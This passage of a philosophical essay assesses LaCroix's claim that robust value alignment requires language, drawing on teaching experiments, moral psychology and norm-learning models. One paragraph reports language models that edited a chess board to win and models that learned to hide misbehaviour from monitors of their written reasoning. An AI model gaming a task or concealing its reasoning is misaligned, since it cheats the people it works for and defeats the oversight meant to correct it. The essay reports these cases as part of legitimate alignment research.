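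Even an agent with the same aims as the principal can let her down. In one of LaCroix's examples, the principal picks a number and the agent has to guess it, and both win if the guess is right. They want exactly the same thing, but if the number is between 1 and 10, the agent will be wrong nine times out of ten. LaCroix therefore holds that missing information decides whether a problem can arise:

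| | Same aims | Different aims |
|---|---|---|
| Both have all the relevant information | No problem | No problem, because a contract can control the agent |
| Some information is missing or hidden | Possible problem | Possible problem |

LaCroix argues that a problem of missing information can be solved only by communicating information, and that more complex problems require richer means of communication. LaCroix considers language uniquely rich and concludes that complex cases of value alignment require it.

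Language is so rich because it is compositional, which means that an expression's meaning depends on what its parts mean and how they are combined. Some combinations are trivial, such as "pink circle", which describes anything that is both pink and a circle. But a care worker can also tell a robot, "Don't wake her unless the doctor has asked to see her." The word "unless" combines two familiar ideas into a rule with an exception, and the robot can understand the rule without having heard that sentence before. It is hard to see how anyone could convey the same rule by frowning or pointing.

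LaCroix calls alignment "robust" when the two parties' values are close enough to perfectly aligned for their situation. Small misjudgments of people's wishes are acceptable in a robot that fetches snacks but not in one that gives out medicine. He deliberately leaves the term vague because how close the values must be depends on the stakes.

### Rigid objectives and human children

LaCroix's other argument compares today's AI systems with those of the 1970s and 1980s, which followed rules written by people and were too rigid, because nobody can write a rule for every situation. Machine learning made the behaviour of AI systems flexible, but people still have to write the objective function (such as a reward function), the formula that measures how well a system is doing. The formula only approximates what people want, and it stays the same when their values change. LaCroix concludes that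 objectives must become flexible too, and that this requires language.

The analogy seems to support the opposite conclusion. LaCroix himself says that machine learning succeeded because networks can pick up knowledge that people find hard to put into words. If the same approach works for objectives, an agent should learn them from examples, as inverse reinforcement learning already does.

LaCroix replies that many different reward functions can explain the same behaviour, as the onion game showed, and that behaviour is only a rough guide to what people value. He also objects that the method falsely assumes people behave optimally, but this applies only to its simplest versions, since the usual model of pedestrians already allows for mistakes. Finally, he argues that asking people what they want is much faster than watching them, and that there may be no time to watch when the stakes are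 high.

He also appeals to evidence about people. Parents only partly control their children, who are as intelligent as they are, yet the children usually come to share many of their values. Parents and children can also talk to each other. Researchers on human evolution think that language and cooperation developed together. Some kinds of cooperation last only if people know one another's reputations, which they learn largely through gossip. Children's understanding of other people's thoughts is closely tied to their language.

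This evidence shows that language and human morality are associated, but it is much weaker evidence that morality could not develop without language, because children's memory and self-control improve over the same years as their speech. According to LaCroix's earlier version, infants help others from about 14 months, and begin sharing and comforting between the ages of one and two. Definite judgements of right and wrong come at about three. So the desire to help appears before children acquire most of their language, and moral judgements appear later. This timing is also consistent with Heyes's view that children learn normative commentary mainly through conversation.

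### Knowing what people want without caring

The fine in the contract works only because the mechanic wants to keep the money. An agent could know exactly what the owner wants and still have no reason to do it. In the earlier version, LaCroix acknowledges that information alone cannot cause action and that a contract needs adequate incentives or penalties, but treats information as more basic because someone has to understand a penalty before it can change their aims. Even if that is right, an agent could understand a penalty without minding it.

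*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) lists several cases in which language models broke rules. Some models that could not beat a chess program by playing normally edited the board instead. In another experiment, researchers penalised models for misbehaviour that was visible in their written reasoning. With enough of this training, the models kept misbehaving but concealed it. The researchers and the models shared a language, but the training taught the models to reveal less in it.

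LaCroix could reply that an AI system's objective function is its contract, and that designers who knew everything relevant could write one that made the system behave as they wished. But he notes that a system trained on an accurate objective can still behave in ways far from it. The economists' result also assumes that the principal can set the terms and make the agent accept them. A car owner can refuse to pay, but people may not have that kind of power over a very capable AI system, even if it tells them everything it knows.

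The argument also treats two kinds of missing information as one. The car owner doesn't know what the mechanic has done, just as people can lack information about what an AI system is doing. The person guessing a number doesn't know what the other person has in mind, just as an AI system can lack information about people's values. Language might help with both problems, but people can also inspect a system's records or test its behaviour. They may have to if they doubt that the system is honest, because it could give them false information, just as a mechanic could lie about worn brakes.

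### The best way and the only way

Language could be the best way to convey values without being the only way. The argument that it is necessary also needs the premise that no poorer signal could convey enough. A learner might make up for a poor signal by watching for longer, seeing people in more varied settings, or having a teacher who acts in order to be understood. LaCroix's point about speed shows that language is necessary only where there is no time for these alternatives.

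In his earlier version, he concedes that rewards and punishments such as food or a shock may align simple objectives. He adds that specifying values becomes exponentially harder as the values and their surroundings become more complex, but he does not say at what point rewards stop being enough. This makes the claim hard to test. If an agent without language learned to behave well in a crowded hospital, a defender of the claim could say that the hospital was simple enough for rewards to work, or that the alignment was not robust.

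Language also doesn't remove ambiguity. LaCroix compares the problem of inferring rewards from behaviour with the philosophical problem of rule-following, associated with Ludwig Wittgenstein and Saul Kripke. But Kripke's main example concerned the meaning of a word. A person's past use of "plus" fits ordinary addition, but it also fits a strange rule that gives 5 for any numbers larger than she has yet added. If this ambiguity prevents behaviour from conveying values, it should prevent words from conveying them too. In practice, people understand words because they share many assumptions, which also help them understand behaviour.

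LaCroix accepts that his arguments may establish only the weaker claim that language is highly valuable for aligning values. Experiments on teaching provide fairly good evidence for this weaker claim.

### Telling and showing

Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), in *Show or Tell?*, had people play a game in pairs. The learner had 8 seconds to steer a robot around a screen and collect coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points. Shape and colour determined the points, but the learner didn't know how. After each of the ten rounds, the teacher either sent the learner written messages or played the same round while the learner watched. Some teachers saw the shapes and colours as well as the points. Others saw only where the objects were and what they were worth. These were the average final scores:

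| How the teacher taught | Teacher saw shapes and colours | Teacher saw only positions and points |
|---|---|---|
| Written messages | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstrations | 98 | 105 |

People who played without a teacher also averaged 59, so messages from teachers who couldn't see what the learner saw didn't raise scores on average. A teacher who saw the colours could write that pink was good, but one who didn't could only write things like "top left corner is the best", which was no help in the next round. A demonstration still worked because the learner could see which shapes the teacher was collecting.

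This is awkward for LaCroix, who argues that parties with less in common need richer language, and that people would have very little in common with a superintelligent machine. In the game, having less in common made language useless, but demonstration worked as well as before. Similarly, a care robot that navigates by measuring distances might be unable to use the request "don't crowd her" if it has no category for crowding, but it could still learn from someone who walks past the resident at a comfortable distance. However, the messages in the game went only one way. If the learner had been able to reply "I see pink and yellow shapes", the pair might have solved the problem in one exchange.

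In a later paper, also called *Show or tell?* (2023), Sumers, Ho and colleagues varied how complicated the rule was. Objects were pink or blue, square or triangular, and solid or hollow, and each of the eight kinds was either good or bad. An easy rule might be that everything blue is good. A harder one is that solid pink shapes and hollow blue shapes are good. Under that rule, colour alone doesn't help the learner, because half the shapes of each colour are good.

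There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to divide eight kinds of object into good and bad. Each time a learner finds out whether one more kind is good or bad, the number of remaining possibilities halves. A demonstration that reveals three kinds still leaves 32, and the learner has to guess which is most likely. A teacher who uses words can state the harder rule in one short sentence.

In the first experiment, with 416 people, teaching by language worked better overall than teaching by demonstration, and its advantage grew as the rules became more complicated. Learners who had watched demonstrations tended to settle on a rule that was too simple. For instance, someone whose teacher had collected mostly triangles might conclude that all triangles were good and everything else was bad. In the second experiment, with 568 people, some teachers again couldn't see colour, shape or fill. This severely impaired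 teaching by language but not teaching by demonstration.

The rule against waking a resident unless the doctor has requested it is more like the harder rules, because the agent has to consider both whether she is asleep and whether the doctor has asked. An agent that learned by watching might well learn a simpler rule, such as never waking anybody.

But these demonstrations may have been less informative than they could have been. In the second experiment, 75% of them earned the highest possible score for the round, so most teachers were apparently just playing well. People can do more than play well when they mean to teach. In *Showing versus Doing*, first published in 2016, participants moved across coloured tiles, either just doing the task or showing someone else how it worked. Those who were showing visited a greater variety of safe tiles and revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared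 with 0.10 times for the others. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulated teacher also took detours to show a robot where the good areas were.

Simulated teachers and learners show much the same pattern as people. In *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023), pairs of agents developed their own ways of teaching, and demonstration worked better on easy tasks while language worked better on hard ones. Teaching through language also suffered less when the teacher was not very competent. *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit Facilitates the Human Capacity for Cumulative Culture* describes research in which people learning to make stone tools did better with spoken teaching than with imitation or gestures. The paper concludes that direct verbal teaching is particularly useful for learning a complex skill or a cultural norm accurately,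 while imitation may be preferable for simpler things or when the learner needs to adapt them.

The kind of language matters too. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes instructions, which tell an agent what to do ("go round behind the sofa"), from descriptions, which tell it what is good or bad ("people hate it when something blocks the television"). Instructions are better for an agent with little independence. Descriptions are better for one that will have to act by itself, because the description in this example still applies after somebody moves the sofa, when the instruction is useless.

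LaCroix's earlier version quotes a related paper, *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and Ho, 2022), which describes language as an intuitive and expressive way to tell agents about rewards. The same paper says that natural language is often hard for machines to learn from, because people use it for everything from concrete instructions to abstract descriptions. This was a bigger obstacle in 2022 than it is now.

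### Who needs to have the language?

In his earlier version, LaCroix writes that robust alignment between two parties is possible only if *those parties* can communicate in language. So on his view, the agent itself needs language, not just its teachers. But the designers of Chen and colleagues' simulated walkers and Yang and colleagues' agent used language to work out what they wanted, then gave it to the agents as numbers.

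This is a real alternative to talking to the agent, but it is slow because any change in the norm requires more training. LaCroix emphasises that language lets people correct an agent on the spot. The *NormGym* results also suggest that understanding words helps an agent a great deal, since GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about twice as often when Li and colleagues told it the norm as when it had to infer it.

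LaCroix does not find language models reassuring. He argues that they learn the form of language without its meaning, so their output is literally meaningless. But he also says that a merely functional understanding of language would be enough to solve some problems of unequal information, and a model that usually obeys an unfamiliar norm after being told it seems to have that understanding. He adds that if a future model did understand language and brought us closer to alignment, this would be further evidence for his claim. That evidence would be weak, because it would show that language had helped, not that an agent without language must fail.

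LaCroix's claim is also about how information passes between parties, not how the learner stores it. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents hold rules in a form that resembles language, but they learn the rules by watching. LaCroix blurs this distinction when he answers the objection that a future device could make language unnecessary by reading a person's values directly from the brain. He replies that the device would still be transmitting language because, according to one theory, people think in a mental language. If anything built from meaningful parts counts as language, his claim becomes easier to defend but much less interesting, because it no longer implies that anyone needs to talk.

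### Moral skill that people cannot put into words

Some philosophers think that acting well is more a skill than a matter of following rules. Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart argued that people develop ethical expertise in the same way as other expertise, such as driving. A learner changes gear at the speed the instructor has named, while an experienced driver does it by feel and may drive worse when trying to remember the rule. Similarly, a person with enough ethical experience sees what a situation calls for, such as leaving a grieving friend alone, but may be unable to say how she knows.

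If this is right, people cannot tell an AI system the most important part of what they know about acting well, because they cannot put it into words. Demonstration and practice would then be the main way to pass it on. However, beginners in the Dreyfus brothers' account start with rules that an instructor states in words. The account therefore suggests that experts do not need rules while they act, but not that they could have become experts without them.

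The philosopher Peter Railton argues that quick moral feelings, such as unease about a plan, can come from a sophisticated kind of learning from experience, in which people build up a picture of how actions affect others and correct it when things turn out differently than they expected. A feeling learned this way can guide someone in a case for which she has never heard a rule.

In *Building machines that learn and think about morality*, Burr and Keeling relate a similar distinction in reinforcement learning to theories of how people make moral judgements. A model-free learner stores how well each action has turned out, while a model-based learner predicts what an action would lead to and judges that. Suppose a care robot has often earned smiles by handing out peanuts. When a resident with a peanut allergy arrives, a model-free robot will offer her peanuts too. A model-based robot could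 foresee the harm if it had learned what peanuts do to people with the allergy, even if nobody had ever told it off for offering them peanuts. Railton's account of moral learning is closer to the model-based kind.

The philosopher Julia Haas proposes to study such learning in "moral gridworlds", simulated worlds made of squares. In the example in *Passing the Moral Turing Test*, an agent learns to trade off profit against fair dealing. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *How the evaluative nature of the mind might help in designing moral AI* reports Haas's broader idea that if human minds work by assigning values to things, we should reconsider whether artificial agents can have moral cognition.

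Suppose a hypothetical agent can sell something at a fair price for a profit of 6 or cheat the buyer for a profit of 10. If it has learned to value fair dealing at 5, the fair sale is worth 11 to it, so it deals honestly. If cheating brought in 15, it would cheat. Critics might say that weighing fairness against profit in this way isn't morality at all.

Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, propose a test of moral motivation that researchers could use on both people and machines. They argue that morally motivated behaviour should persist as it requires more sacrifice, so researchers should increase the sacrifice and see when an agent gives up. The test needs no language. However, people's own willingness to do the right thing depends partly on how much they must sacrifice, so an agent that gives up at some point may still be no worse than a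 person.

Brennan and colleagues analyse a similar choice between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. An agent with fixed weights gives each option a score and then chooses by this formula:

probability of breaking the rule = 1 / (1 + exp(score for the rule − score for the task))

If the rule scores 4 and the task scores 1, the agent breaks the rule about 5% of the time. If the task becomes important enough to score 8, the agent breaks the rule 98% of the time, even where people never approve of breaking it.

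The alternative is an agent that counts what people reward in each kind of situation and acts accordingly. Leaving aside its initial beliefs, an agent that people have rewarded 90 times for following the rule and 10 times for completing the task will follow the rule 90% of the time. It needs no language for this, and a larger prize for the task doesn't change the counts. Brennan and colleagues call this process socialisation and prove that, with enough experience, the agent's choices come to match the trade-offs people reward.

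Later training can undo the agent's socialisation. After 20 rounds of training that reward only the task, the agent will follow the rule 75% of the time, and after 80 rounds only half the time. An agent with ten times as much experience of people would need 800 rounds to fall to half, but it would begin to break the rule more often long before then. An agent that forgets old experience is easier to corrupt, and a community that rewards bad conduct will socialise the agent badly. The agent in this model has only two actions, and the designer has already divided the world into situations, so the agent doesn't have to work out which situation it is in or what the rule is. The model answers LaCroix's claim only for a case he would probably call simple.

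### Values before words

Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* that developers have been building robots in the wrong order. Many robots today start from a language model, and developers then add vision and movement. Children first learn how the physical and social world works by acting in it, and words get their meaning from this experience. For example, a child who has dropped a few cups knows what "fragile" means before she hears the word.

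Pezzulo and colleagues think this order could matter for values too. In their view, people's concern for others depends on bodily systems for emotion, empathy and attachment. Living things also have needs from the beginning, so some outcomes are good or bad for them without anyone defining a reward. A robot trained through continuous interaction with people and other agents might come to share their picture of the world, including their norms. *How to build nice robots* (Stenseke, 2025) takes a related approach based on virtue ethics, the view that morality is primarily a matter of good character, which people acquire through practice.

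This is a more direct reply to LaCroix than the argument from skill, because it addresses the agent that understands but does not care. If caring about others comes from something like attachment, more information will not produce it, whether in words or not. But Pezzulo and colleagues are describing a research programme, and nobody has yet raised a robot this way. They say it is unclear which features of living things are essential and which are accidents of evolution, and they allow that today's methods might eventually reach similar results. Neuroscience is not yet precise enough for engineers to build from. They also include language in what people and robots would come to share, so they argue that it should come later, not that a robot could do without it.

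A robot with needs of its own might also be harder to align than Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot, which wants no coffee for itself.

### Sanctions as messages

In the berry games, a sanction was a loss of points or time. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, think that this misrepresents how sanctions work among people. They model a person as something like a language model, which continues a pattern based on what came before. In their account, a person called Alice acts by predicting her own next action and then doing it. Her prediction depends on what kind of situation she is in, what kind of person she is, and what such a person does in such a situation. She does not assign a number to how good each option is.

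A sanction is information from other people that changes which action is more likely. Suppose Alice sees an apple and a banana, and the model gives a 70% chance that she will eat the apple. Adding a memory of somebody being scolded for eating an apple in this house lowers the chance to 20%. The memory is a sanction even though Alice has lost nothing and the scolding was not aimed at her. Leibo and colleagues define behaviour as normative if a widely shared, conventional pattern of such sanctions encourages it or discourages the alternative.

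This helps to explain why people learn so much from gossip. If someone tells a friend that the prime minister behaved disgracefully, the prime minister suffers no penalty, but the friend learns something about how prime ministers should behave. Under the theory, a community can also decide what counts as disapproval. A hand gesture that is friendly in one place can be an insult in another, so a robot whose designers fixed the value of each gesture in advance will misread it in one of those places.

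Leibo and colleagues say that learning from other people's sanctions is a challenge for standard reinforcement learning. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents did it without language, using a classifier built for the purpose. But they could learn only from sanctions that at least one of them saw, and they had no way to gossip.

The theory divides norms into explicit ones, which people can state precisely, and implicit ones, which guide behaviour but are hard to put into words, such as how close to stand in conversation. People can follow an explicit norm as soon as they hear it, whereas implicit norms become part of the network through repeated experience. Leibo and colleagues, like Dreyfus and Railton, think implicit norms guide most social behaviour. An agent could therefore learn many of its society's norms without anybody stating them, even if it needs language to understand that society.

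Leibo and colleagues' theory can't settle whether language is necessary, because it starts with agents that already have it. They chose this starting point deliberately so that they could leave open how a person first acquires a culture, and they accept that their approach explains less about where culture came from. They also describe every observation and action as text. The model receives a frown as a written description, so something else must already have recognised it as a frown.
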